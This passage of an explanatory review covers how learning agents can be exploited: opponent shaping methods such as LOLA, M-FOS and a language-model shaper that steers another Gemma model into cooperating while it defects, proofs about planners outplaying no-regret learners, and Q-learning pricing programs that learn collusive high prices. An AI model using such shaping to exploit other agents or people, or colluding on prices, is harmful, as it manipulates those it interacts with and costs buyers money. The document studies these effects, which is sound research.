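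Both adversaries moved the results toward their own goals. The profit-seeking one earned significantly more than the fair one or a program that repaid at random, and the fair one produced the smallest gap between the players' earnings. But the researchers didn't compare the profit-seeking adversary with people in the same role, so we don't know whether it earns more than an ordinary human player would. Each person also played only one ten-round game, and someone who saw the repayments stop might invest less the next time.

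## Can an agent profit by steering how others learn?

An extortionate strategy stays the same throughout a game, so it profits only if the partner learns to cooperate with it. An agent can also vary its play as the partner learns, choosing each move partly to influence what the partner learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. The baseline is a naive learner, an algorithm that improves its own play as if the other players never changed theirs.

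A naive learner's strategy depends on adjustable parameters. After a batch of games, the learner estimates how its payoff would change if it adjusted each parameter slightly while the opponent kept playing the same way. It then takes a small step along the gradient, the direction that raises its payoff fastest. This works well against a fixed opponent. But if the opponent is also learning, the naive learner's play affects the opponent's next step, and the naive learner makes no use of that influence.

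### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a learning rule called LOLA that does use it. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the agent and the opponent, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. A naive learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after the opponent's next learning step. It assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, so that

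Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂,

where η is the size of the step. If the step is small, the agent's payoff after it is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

LOLA follows the gradient of this expression with respect to θ₁, treating ∂V₁/∂θ₂ as a constant:

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The part before the plus sign is the naive learner's gradient. The part after it, the shaping term, is the product of how much the agent gains when the opponent's parameter rises and how much the agent's own parameter changes the opponent's learning step.

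Suppose the agent chooses a number x and earns −x²/2 + 2y, while the opponent chooses y and earns xy − y²/2. If both are naive learners, the agent's gradient is −x, so x shrinks to 0. The opponent's gradient is x − y, so y follows x to 0, and both earn 0. The agent would benefit from a larger y, but the opponent raises y only if x is larger.

If the agent uses LOLA with η = 0.5, the shaping term is 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1. The agent's gradient becomes 1 − x, and both players settle at 1. The agent could then earn half a point more by dropping x to 0, but y would start to fall as a result.

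| Agent's learning rule | x and y | Agent | Opponent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LOLA, η = 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| LOLA, η = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| LOLA, η = 2.5 | 5 | −2.5 | 12.5 | 10 |

The agent can earn at most 2 this way, its Stackelberg value, because the opponent always ends up matching x. With η = 0.5, the agent underestimates how far the opponent will eventually follow and stops too early. With η = 2.5, it overestimates how far the opponent will follow and earns less than a naive learner would, although the opponent's payoff and the combined payoff both rise.

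### LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets −3. A player therefore scores 1 point less in the current round by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the partner does.

Suppose the agent's chance of cooperating is r higher after the partner cooperates than after the partner defects. By cooperating, the partner loses 1 point now and gains 2r points on average in the next round. Each round is weighted at 96 percent of the one before, so cooperating raises the partner's weighted total when r is above 0.52. Two naive learners usually end up defecting, but LOLA's shaping term favours a higher r, because an agent that responds more strongly pushes the partner's next learning step toward cooperation.

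Two LOLA agents played in line with tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for two naive learners. These were the average payoffs per round:

| Agent | Counterpart | Agent's payoff | Counterpart's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 | −3.98 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 | −2.82 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 | −2.08 |
| Second-order LOLA | LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 | −2.31 |

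An agent gains by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whether its counterpart is a naive learner or another LOLA agent. The LOLA agent earns more than a naive counterpart, but the naive learner also earns 0.45 more than it would against another naive learner.

Second-order LOLA assumes that its opponent uses LOLA and tries to shape how that opponent learns. It left both players worse off than two ordinary LOLA agents playing each other. Foerster and colleagues saw this as an encouraging sign that LOLA is hard to exploit, but they warned that an attacker might succeed by searching more widely instead of following gradients.

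### Shaping a whole learning run

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced such an attacker, M-FOS. It treats the opponent's entire learning run as one long game, in which each turn is a complete repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each turn, the opponent updates its strategy with its own algorithm, and M-FOS chooses its own next strategy. After 100 updates the run ends, and a new opponent starts from a random strategy. Over many runs, M-FOS learns by trial and error which choices raise its total payoff over a run. It therefore doesn't need to calculate the gradient of the opponent's learning, and it can give up payoff early to earn more later.

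Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS in the Coin Game, where two players move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Their prisoner's dilemma used the same payoffs as the LOLA experiments.

| Game | Players | First player | Second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
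| Prisoner's dilemma | Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 | −3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 | −2.65 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 | −2.82 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 | −2.02 |
| Coin Game | Naive and naive | 4.25 | 4.25 | 8.50 |
| Coin Game | M-FOS and naive | 44.26 | −24.62 | 19.64 |
| Coin Game | M-FOS and M-FOS | 20.56 | 20.56 | 41.12 |

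In both games, the naive learner earned less against M-FOS than against another naive learner, but the two players' combined payoff was higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner earned less than the −2 it could have secured by always defecting. A fixed extortionate strategy can't push a best-responding partner below that level. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between something like extortion and defection. The learner's strategy changed only in small steps, so it was always out of date.

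The researchers then replaced the naive learner with an opponent that could see M-FOS's next strategy and play nearly the best response to it. M-FOS still earned −0.71 per round, this time by playing a strategy that closely approximated Press and Dyson's extortion.

These payoffs favour M-FOS partly because Lu and colleagues trained it with two procedures and reported the better result for each opponent. With one procedure, M-FOS and LOLA ended up close to mutual cooperation, at −1.03 and −1.02. With the other, M-FOS exploited LOLA but earned only −0.75 against the naive learner, which got −1.69, more than it gets against another naive learner. Neither procedure produced both of the exploitation results in the table.

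### One language model shapes another

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi adapted this approach to language models and called the result ShapeLLM. Two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, played games of 20 rounds, choosing each move by producing a single letter. The opponent, a naive learner, saw the last round's moves and updated its parameters after every game. The shaper also saw how often each combination of moves had occurred so far. It updated only after five games, to raise its total score over all five, so its training covered several of the opponent's updates.

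After training, the researchers had each pair play 100 games. The baseline is two naive learners.

| Game | Each naive learner in the baseline | Shaper | Opponent | Total, baseline → with shaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 2.00 → 4.06 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 → 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 4.00 → 3.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 2.60 → 7.92 |

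In chicken, two players drive at each other and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, both get −5. Pairs of naive learners settled into one of the two unequal outcomes, so each player averaged 2. The shaper got its opponent to always swerve, so the shaper received 3 and the opponent 1, which left their total unchanged.

In the stag hunt, two players get 4 each by hunting a stag together, but a player who tries it alone gets nothing. Hunting hares is safer, but the players get only 1 each if both do it. 90 percent of the naive pairs ended up hunting hares. The shaper led its opponent to hunt the stag with it, and both gained equally.

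The most extreme result came from the prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. An opponent can guarantee itself at least 1 point per round by always defecting, and if it averages at least that much, the shaper can average at most 3.67. The shaper exceeded that limit because its opponent kept cooperating while earning almost nothing. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the opponent kept cooperating, and finally reduced it further. By then the opponent probably defected too rarely to learn that defecting would earn it more. The final test doesn't show whether the opponent would have recovered with more training.

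Seeing more of the past doesn't explain these gains. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a naive learner a running count of the moves in each game, play still ended in mutual defection. In chicken, the count seemed to help at first, but the advantage reversed when the researchers changed the letters standing for the opponent's moves. The original letters had made the opponent likely to swerve from the start. ShapeLLM earned close to the maximum with either set of letters.

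In another experiment, the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 3 to 6, while the opponent's payoffs stayed the same. Every run then reached mutual cooperation, and the opponent earned 2.86 instead of 1. The same method can therefore exploit a learner or help it, depending on what the shaper is rewarded for.

This is strong evidence that one small language model can shape another, but all the opponents were naive learners and all the games had two players with two moves each. The researchers also adjusted the shaper's training settings from game to game and sometimes for a particular opponent. An agent that meets an unfamiliar learner couldn't be tuned for it in advance.

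### What the shaper has to know

LOLA requires the opponent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. Competitors would rarely reveal these, so Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the opponent's parameters from its moves. In the Coin Game, pairs of LOLA agents with full access picked up their own colour about 80 percent of the time. Pairs that used estimates did so about 60 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected from players who ignore colour.

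M-FOS doesn't need to know the opponent's learning rule, but in the prisoner's dilemma it is given the opponent's exact strategy after every update, while in the Coin Game it is given only past play. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) points out that even in the Coin Game, the original M-FOS averages over a batch of games at each update to make sure it has the information it needs. An agent that plays one opponent only once would have no batch to average over.

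*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DUOS, a system that aims to shape opponents without inside information during play. DUOS learns a rule for updating its strategy from the moves it has seen, its own rewards and its own payoff matrix. It learned this rule by playing against copies of itself, naive learners, and opponents that nearly always cooperate or nearly always defect. Further training added opponents trained to exploit it. In a tournament against earlier shaping methods, some of which could see their opponents' strategies or parameters, DUOS had the highest average score after the researchers put scores from the different games on a common scale.

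DUOS also scored highest when the tournament's entrants played copies of themselves, but this is weaker evidence for self-interested shaping. When two copies trained together, Lee and colleagues gave each one the average of their payoffs, which removes the reason to exploit a copy.

These methods rely on practice instead of knowledge of the opponent. ShapeLLM trained alongside the opponent it later exploited, and M-FOS practised on many learning runs of the same algorithm. The Go attackers also needed a copy of KataGo to practise against.

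An agent can also try to shape its opponents' beliefs instead of their parameters. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) calculates how an action will change an opponent's beliefs over several steps. This could improve play in simple games with mixed motives. In more complex games with hidden roles, the results depended heavily on how well the agent estimated its future payoffs and how strongly it weighted the shaping term.

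### When both sides shape

LOLA assumes its opponent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt itself.

In the prisoner's dilemma this does little harm, but in chicken it can do a lot. Lu and colleagues used a version in which a crash costs each player 100 points, and a player who goes straight while the other swerves takes 1 point from them. LOLA earned 0.94 per round against a naive learner, which lost 0.97. Two LOLA agents lost an average of 85.96 each because both went straight to try to make the other swerve.

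Researchers later developed methods to fix this. According to *LOQA* (2024), Stable Opponent Shaping mixes LOLA with a more cautious rule that has stronger convergence guarantees, while COLA removes the false assumption about the opponent. Two M-FOS agents avoided the crashes in chicken, averaging −0.01 each, after Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS against naive learners and then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. Training partners strongly affect what M-FOS learns. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly learns to exploit naive learners when trained against them, while two shapers trained together learn to reciprocate.

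Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents can learn to shape each other without a special algorithm for it. Their agents were small neural networks that read the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its training matches against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without knowing which it was facing. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

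The researchers separated the process into stages, first training an agent only on the fixed strategies. This agent learned to recognise its opponent and adjust during the match, even though its parameters no longer changed. They then trained a new agent against it, which learned to extort it by exploiting those adjustments. When two extortioners trained together, each pushed the other toward cooperation.

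Removing the fixed strategies led to mutual defection. So did telling the agents whom they were playing, probably because they no longer needed to learn from the opponent's moves and a shaper therefore couldn't steer their learning.

Extortion was only sometimes better than cooperation in these experiments. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 1 point per round. With the researchers' own training algorithm, the extortioner earned about 0.9 points. With a standard algorithm, it earned about 1.25, but some pairs of extortioners trained this way later returned to mutual defection. Weis and colleagues expect the same process to work in large language models, which also adapt to what they read during a conversation, but didn't test any.

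### Adding more players

With more players, a shaper has less influence over the result and more learners to keep track of. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) tested LOLA and SHAPER (a simplified relative of M-FOS) in four games with three to five players. A single SHAPER exploited the naive learners in every game with three players. With four or five, its success varied, and its advantage in total payoff over naive learning shrank. It had the most trouble in games where a majority must cooperate before anyone benefits.

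Adding more shapers helped in some games and hurt in others. In the snowdrift game, one player has to clear a road that everyone uses, and extra shapers raised the total payoff by making it easier to settle which naive learner would do the work. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. When most players were shapers, they exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that the total fell. In a three-player stag hunt that required two hunters, two shapers coordinated, with one hunting and the other free-riding. Souly and colleagues did not find such successful coordination in larger groups.

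Advantage Alignment, a newer method described in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), builds reciprocity into the learning rule and can handle more than two agents. It uses an action's advantage, which is how much better a player does after the action than that player would normally expect. The agent adds the other players' advantages, weighted by how well it did in earlier rounds, to its own. After good rounds it therefore favours actions that help the others, and after bad rounds it favours actions that hurt them, much like tit-for-tat. The agent has to estimate the other players' payoffs to do this, so it still needs more information than a naive learner.

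## Can a planner outplay a standard learning algorithm?

The shaping methods in the previous section learned to steer particular opponents through practice. Researchers have proved how much an agent can gain by planning ahead against a learner that uses one of the standard algorithms of learning theory. The agent in these proofs, called the planner, knows both players' payoffs and considers how its moves will affect the learner's later choices.

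### What commitment is worth

In the following game, the planner chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. The planner's payoff comes first.

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Planner plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Planner plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Top always earns the planner 1 more than bottom. The learner's best response to top is left, so the only Nash equilibrium is top and left, where the planner gets 2 and the learner gets 1.

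The planner can do better by committing to play bottom some of the time, even though bottom earns it less than top against either column. If it plays each row half the time, left and right both earn the learner 0.5 on average. The definition of the Stackelberg value assumes that the learner breaks such ties in the planner's favour, so the learner plays right and the planner averages 3.5.

| Planner's commitment | Learner's response | Planner | Learner | Total |
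|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always top (equilibrium) | Left | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Always bottom | Right | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Each row half the time | Right | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

If the planner plays top with probability p, right remains a best response as long as p is at most 1/2, and the planner earns 3 + p. The Stackelberg value is therefore 3.5. Switching from equilibrium to always playing bottom raises the planner's payoff by 1 without reducing the learner's. Playing top half the time instead raises the planner's payoff by another 0.5 and lowers the learner's by the same amount.

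In a single round, the learner would have no reason to believe this commitment, because a planner that expects the learner to play right earns more by playing top. Over many rounds, the planner can establish the commitment by keeping to it, because a learning algorithm responds to what the planner has done.

### Regret and swap regret

A learner's regret is, as before, its shortfall against the best single action in hindsight. Swap regret is a stricter measure. It asks how much more the learner would have earned by replacing each of its actions with another wherever it occurred, such as playing right whenever it had played left. If the learner played a₁, a₂, … and the planner b₁, b₂, …, the average swap regret after T rounds is

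(1/T) · max_π Σ [u(π(aₜ), bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

where u is the learner's payoff and π ranges over all rules that assign a replacement to each action. Replacing everything with one action is such a rule, so low swap regret implies low regret. The reverse isn't true if the learner has three or more actions.

Many common no-regret algorithms are mean-based, which means they rarely play an action that would have earned much less so far than another. Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, is a standard example. It chooses action j with probability proportional to exp(η·Sⱼ), where Sⱼ is the total that action j would have earned so far and η is the learning rate.

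### What a planner can secure

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a planner can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner if none of the learner's actions is redundant. An action is redundant if some other action or mix of actions always does at least as well for the learner.

The proof removes the tie by moving the planner slightly away from half and half. In the game above, suppose the planner plays top 45 percent of the time. Right then earns the learner 0.55 per round and left earns 0.45, so each round on left adds 0.1 to the learner's regret. If the learner's regret is at most 1,000 points over a million rounds, it can play left in at most 10,000 of them. The planner averages 3.45 when the learner plays right and 1.45 when it plays left, so its overall average is at least 3.43. In a longer game,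 the planner can move closer to half and half. The planner doesn't need to know which no-regret algorithm the learner uses.

Deng and colleagues also proved that the planner can't beat the Stackelberg value by more than a vanishing amount per round if the learner has no swap regret. Having no swap regret means that in the rounds where the learner played left, left was nearly a best response to the planner's average play in those rounds. The planner therefore earned about what it would have earned by committing to that average, and no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value. The same reasoning applies to the learner's other actions, so the limit holds for the whole game.

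If the learner has only two actions, left and right, any no-regret algorithm provides this protection. The learner could replace left with right, right with left, or do both at once. Low regret rules out a large gain from either single replacement, and the gain from doing both is the sum of those two gains, so it can't be large either.

For example, the planner in the game above could play bottom for the first half of the rounds and top for the second. A mean-based learner soon plays right and keeps playing it, because left's average payoff catches up with right's only at the end. The planner earns 3 per round in the first half and 4 in the second, which again averages 3.5, while the learner averages 0.5.

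The planner also can't exceed the Stackelberg value in constant-sum games. A no-regret learner earns at least about as much as it would have earned by best responding to the planner's average play. The two payoffs add up to a fixed total, so the planner's share can't exceed the value of the game.

### How timing beats a mean-based learner

With three actions for the learner, a planner can earn more than the Stackelberg value. This is the game Deng and colleagues used to prove it, with 0.1 in place of a number that shrinks as the game gets longer:

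| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner gains only when it plays bottom and the learner plays right. If the planner commits to bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is middle, and the planner loses 2. If it commits to bottom half the time or less, it at best breaks even on average when the learner plays right. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0, which the planner can get by always playing top.

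Suppose the planner plays top for the first half of the game and bottom for the second. A learner that always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far starts with left. After the switch, left loses 1 per round, and its total soon falls below zero. Middle fell far behind in the first half and catches up only in the last round. Right stays at zero throughout, so the learner plays it for the last 45 percent of the game.

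| Planner's moves | Learner's moves | Planner | Learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always top (an equilibrium) | Left | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Top, then bottom | Left, then right | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Top, then bottom | Left, then middle | −0.90 | 0.45 | −0.45 |

The planner gains 0.9 per round over the equilibrium, while the learner loses only 0.1. The learner has no regret, because no single action would have earned more than 0 over the whole game. But it has a swap regret of 0.45, because it would have earned that much more by switching to middle every time it chose right. A no-swap-regret learner would correct this mistake and make the plan unprofitable.

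Low regret over every interval of the game doesn't fully protect a learner either. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) describes a game with three actions per player and a learner that follows the gradient of its payoff, much like the naive learners in the previous section. The learner has low regret over every interval, but a planner that changes its action whenever the learner settles on a single action averages 1/2 per round, more than the Stackelberg value of 1/3.

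*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) cites a 2018 result that, in some markets, a seller who plans ahead can collect nearly the entire value of the trade from a mean-based buyer.

### Several learners at once

The guarantee of nearly the Stackelberg value can fail when the planner faces more than one learner. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows this with two small examples. In both, one learner chooses top or bottom and the other chooses left or right. Each learner earns 1 if they play top and left or bottom and right, and 0 otherwise. The planner has only one action, so it can't influence them.

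In one example, the planner earns 1 when the learners play bottom and right, but 0 when they play top and left. Its Stackelberg value is 1 if the learners choose the equilibrium that is best for the planner. But learners that start with top and left have no reason to change, so the planner gets 0.

The other example shows that the planner can do worse than in any Nash equilibrium between the learners. The planner earns 1 from top and right, loses 1 from bottom and left, and gets 0 otherwise. It averages 0 in every Nash equilibrium. But the learners can settle into a cycle of top and left, bottom and right, then bottom and left. Neither learner has swap regret. When the row learner plays bottom, for instance, the column learner plays left half the time, so top would have earned the same. The planner averages −1/3 and each learner 2/3, for a total of 1. The total would be 2 if the learners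 always played either top and left or bottom and right.

This cycle is a correlated equilibrium, which is joint play in which no player could gain by replacing one of its actions with another wherever it appears. If the planner commits to a mix and all the learners have no swap regret, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium of the game that the mix creates. D'Andrea proves that the planner can secure nearly the best result available if it assumes that each mix leads to the correlated equilibrium that is worst for the planner. In these two examples, it is guaranteed only 0 and −1/3. A planner with more actions might be able to steer the learners away from such patterns.

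### When both players use learning algorithms

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) examines when two players who both use no-swap-regret algorithms would each want to keep using them. Each player chooses an algorithm before a long repeated game. The algorithms are in equilibrium if neither player could noticeably raise its average payoff by choosing a different one.

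When two players both use no-swap-regret algorithms, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium. A player who switches to planning can get nearly its Stackelberg value but no more, so at least one player gains by switching unless the correlated equilibrium already gives each player its Stackelberg value. If the game has such a correlated equilibrium, some pair of no-swap-regret algorithms is in equilibrium, and if all of its correlated equilibria are like this, every pair is. A computer can check both conditions efficiently.

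Applied to games from this and earlier sections, the test gives:

| Game | Payoffs of two no-swap-regret learners | Stackelberg values | In equilibrium with each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two game above | 2 and 1 | 3.5 and 1 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| Stag hunt | 4 and 4 at best | 4 and 4 | Only if they learn to hunt the stag |
| Matching pennies | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Yes |

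In the prisoner's dilemma, even a planner that plays tit-for-tat can't get a payoff of more than about 1 per round, because a no-regret learner almost stops cooperating. A no-regret learner compares only single moves. The shapers in the previous section did better because their opponents adjusted a strategy for the whole repeated game, including how to respond to the other player's last move.

Brown and colleagues also proved that, in almost all games, two no-swap-regret learners can be in equilibrium only if the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, in which nobody randomises. "Almost all" means the result holds with certainty after small random changes to every payoff.

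The proof starts from a correlated equilibrium that gives one player its Stackelberg value. This equilibrium must be a mix of outcomes the player could bring about by committing to its best strategy. In almost all games, there is only one such outcome, and the other player responds to the commitment with a single action. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that the first player also uses a single action. Each player's action is then a best response to the other's, so the two actions form a pure Nash equilibrium.

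A pure equilibrium is necessary but not sufficient to rule out a gain from planning. The two-by-two game above has one, yet the row player gains 1.5 per round by switching from learning to commitment. Zero-sum games such as matching pennies are an exception to the theorem. They may have no pure equilibrium, but neither player gains by planning because the Stackelberg value equals the equilibrium payoff.

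### How hard is it to find the best plan?

The planner can compute the Stackelberg value efficiently by solving one linear program for each of the learner's actions. Each program finds the planner's most profitable mix among those that make that action a best response. The planner then picks the best of these mixes.

Finding the best sequence of moves against a mean-based learner is harder because every move changes the totals the learner uses to choose later actions. Deng and colleagues treat these totals as coordinates on a map, where the learner prefers different actions in different regions. The planner's moves trace a path across the map, and the planner looks for the most profitable one. They conjectured that the best plan either has no more phases than the learner has actions, or repeats a pattern with no more phases than that.

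Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that, unless P = NP, any efficient planner falls short of the best plan by at least a fixed amount per round in some games. This holds even if the planner knows the learner's rule and can randomise its moves. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which would mean that efficient solutions exist for a huge class of problems that seem to have none.

The proof uses games built from networks of points, some of which are connected. The planner earns rewards by "activating" a point and then "harvesting" it. In one version, a long setup phase lowers the running total for each point's rewarding action to −100. The planner then spends 150 rounds activating a point, which earns it nothing but raises that point's total to 50. It then harvests the point for 50 rounds, earning a reward of about 1 in most of them, while the total falls back to zero.

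The learner also has an alarm action for each connection. If the planner activates two connected points, the alarm's total reaches 150, so the learner plays the alarm and the planner can't harvest the second point. The planner's earnings therefore depend on how many points it can activate without activating any connected pair. An efficient planner that always came close to the best plan would solve the problem of finding a large set of unconnected points, which is known to be hard even if a rough approximation would do.

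The 2026 proof covers a broad class of mean-based learners, whereas earlier results covered fewer. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) proves that the planner's problem is computationally hard against a learner that best-responds to the whole history in each round. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) extends this to multiplicative weights, even when learning is very slow.

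Planning against a learning algorithm can be hard even in games whose equilibria are easy to compute. *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (Overman, 2026) studies games in which the two players' payoffs for each outcome add up to the product of one number for the row and one for the column. Efficient algorithms can find a Nash equilibrium of these games, but approximating the best payoff a planner can get against a continuous form of multiplicative weights is NP-hard.

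In zero-sum games, the planner can simply play the best response to the learner's current mixed strategy in every round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that this falls short of the best possible plan by at most the learner's total regret. If that regret is at most 1,000 points over a million rounds, the shortfall averages at most 0.001 points per round.

### What this means for exploitation in practice

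These hardness results give a learner little protection. They concern specially built games that grow with the number of rounds, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether the problem stays hard after small random changes to the payoffs. The proven loss is also small, at most about 0.02 points per round when the planner's highest payoff is 1. A planner can still secure nearly its Stackelberg value, and it may find a profitable plan without finding the best one. In the three-column game above, changing rows once was enough to profit.

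Overman proves that when both players have two actions, the best plan against his learner never needs more than one switch. In his example, one row trains the learner to play a certain column but pays the planner nothing. The other row pays the planner 1 whenever the learner plays that column. At one fairly slow learning rate, the best plan trains for the first 20 percent of the game and then collects:

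| Planner's strategy | Planner | Learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed mix | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Train, then collect | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.67 |

Both players gain from the planner's deviation, because the learner earns money during training.

Not knowing the learner's payoffs is probably a more serious obstacle for a real planner, which then has to find its best commitment by trying strategies and watching the learner respond. Brown and colleagues constructed games in which this search takes a manageable number of rounds against any no-swap-regret learner. Against one mean-based learner in the same games, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of actions available to the planner. This learner gives so much weight to old rounds that the planner must play each new strategy for longer and longer to see the response. A mean-based learner can therefore be harder to exploit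 than a no-swap-regret learner when the planner doesn't know the payoffs, even though it is easier to exploit when the planner has full information.

A learner's designer can limit the planner to its Stackelberg value by choosing a no-swap-regret algorithm, and efficient ones exist. But the learner can still earn less than its equilibrium payoff. In the two-by-two game at the start, its payoff still falls from 1 to about 0.5.

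Budgets make it harder to protect a learner from a planner. An algorithm that bids for advertising, for example, has to decide whether to spend now or save without knowing what its opponent will do. No learner with a budget can guarantee low regret against every opponent, let alone low swap regret. Fikioris and colleagues built an algorithm that forecasts the opponent's play and chooses the best response it can afford. A planner can't earn noticeably more against it than a version of the Stackelberg value that accounts for budgets. The algorithm also does nearly as well as possible against opponents that rarely change their strategy.

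A learner has to randomise to be safe in every game, because a planner that can simulate a deterministic learner wins every round of matching pennies. In some auctions, a learner can be safe without randomising. Fikioris and colleagues report from their earlier work that a simple deterministic rule resists manipulation in repeated second-price auctions, under a mild assumption about how much the bidders value the items. The rule raises bids after underspending and lowers them after overspending. Large advertising platforms use rules of this kind.

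## When does undercutting pay a pricing algorithm?

Most online firms track their competitors' prices, and two-thirds of those use pricing software, according to a European Commission inquiry cited in *Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Normann and Sternberg, 2021). Some of these programs follow fixed rules, while others learn from their own profits, like the learners in the previous section.

The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. If two sellers' programs settle on a higher price, the sellers gain and the buyers lose. Undercutting means that one seller deviates from that higher price by charging less.

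### How Q-learning reaches high prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learning programs set prices against each other. Q-learning keeps a table that estimates how much each price will earn in each situation, counting later profits as well as the current one. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only the last pair of prices, so its table had 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updates the entry for the situation s it was in and the price a it chose:

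Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[π + δ·max Q(s′, a′)].

Here π is the profit, s′ is the new situation and the maximum is over the prices a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how fast the estimate changes, and the discount factor δ sets how much the next period counts relative to the current one. If α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, and the old estimate and the best estimate in the new situation are both 100, a profit of 6 raises the old estimate only to 100.15.

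At first, the programs mostly try prices at random. Frick (2026) points out in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that they can't learn to collude at this stage, because a rival that picks prices at random doesn't punish a cut. As the random choices become rarer, each program's cuts begin to affect what the other charges next. A program can then learn to stop cutting if low prices follow its cuts. In the 2020 simulations, prices first fell toward the competitive level and then rose.

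This took about a million periods. If prices changed once an hour, that would be 114 years.

### The condition for a profitable cut

High prices could also mean that neither program has discovered that undercutting is profitable. To find out, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price after training. Prices dropped after the cut and then gradually rose again, which suggests that the other program was punishing the cut.

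Punishment deters a cut only if it costs enough. If the cut brings a gain g now and losses L₁, L₂, … in the following periods, it pays when

g > δ·L₁ + δ²·L₂ + δ³·L₃ + …

Suppose a price cut gains 6 now and loses 8, 4 and 2 over the next three periods. With a discount factor of 0.5, the losses are worth 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 5.25 today, so the cut pays. At 0.95, they are worth about 12.9, so it doesn't. The cut breaks even at a discount factor of about 0.55.

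Sellers that change prices often should barely discount profits in the next period. Frick calculates that a discount factor of 0.99 per half hour would multiply the value of a profit one year away by about 10⁻⁷⁷, making it practically worthless. With realistic discounting, the losses from even a mild punishment soon after a price cut therefore count almost in full.

### Cuts forced during training

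Frick tested a faster algorithm, soft actor-critic, in the same kind of market. It uses one neural network to estimate how much each price will earn and another to choose prices. Learning about one price also changes its estimates for nearby prices, whereas Q-learning updates one estimate at a time. Frick ran 100 simulations, each lasting 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices.

In this market, each buyer chooses one firm's product, the other's or neither. Firm i's share of the buyers is

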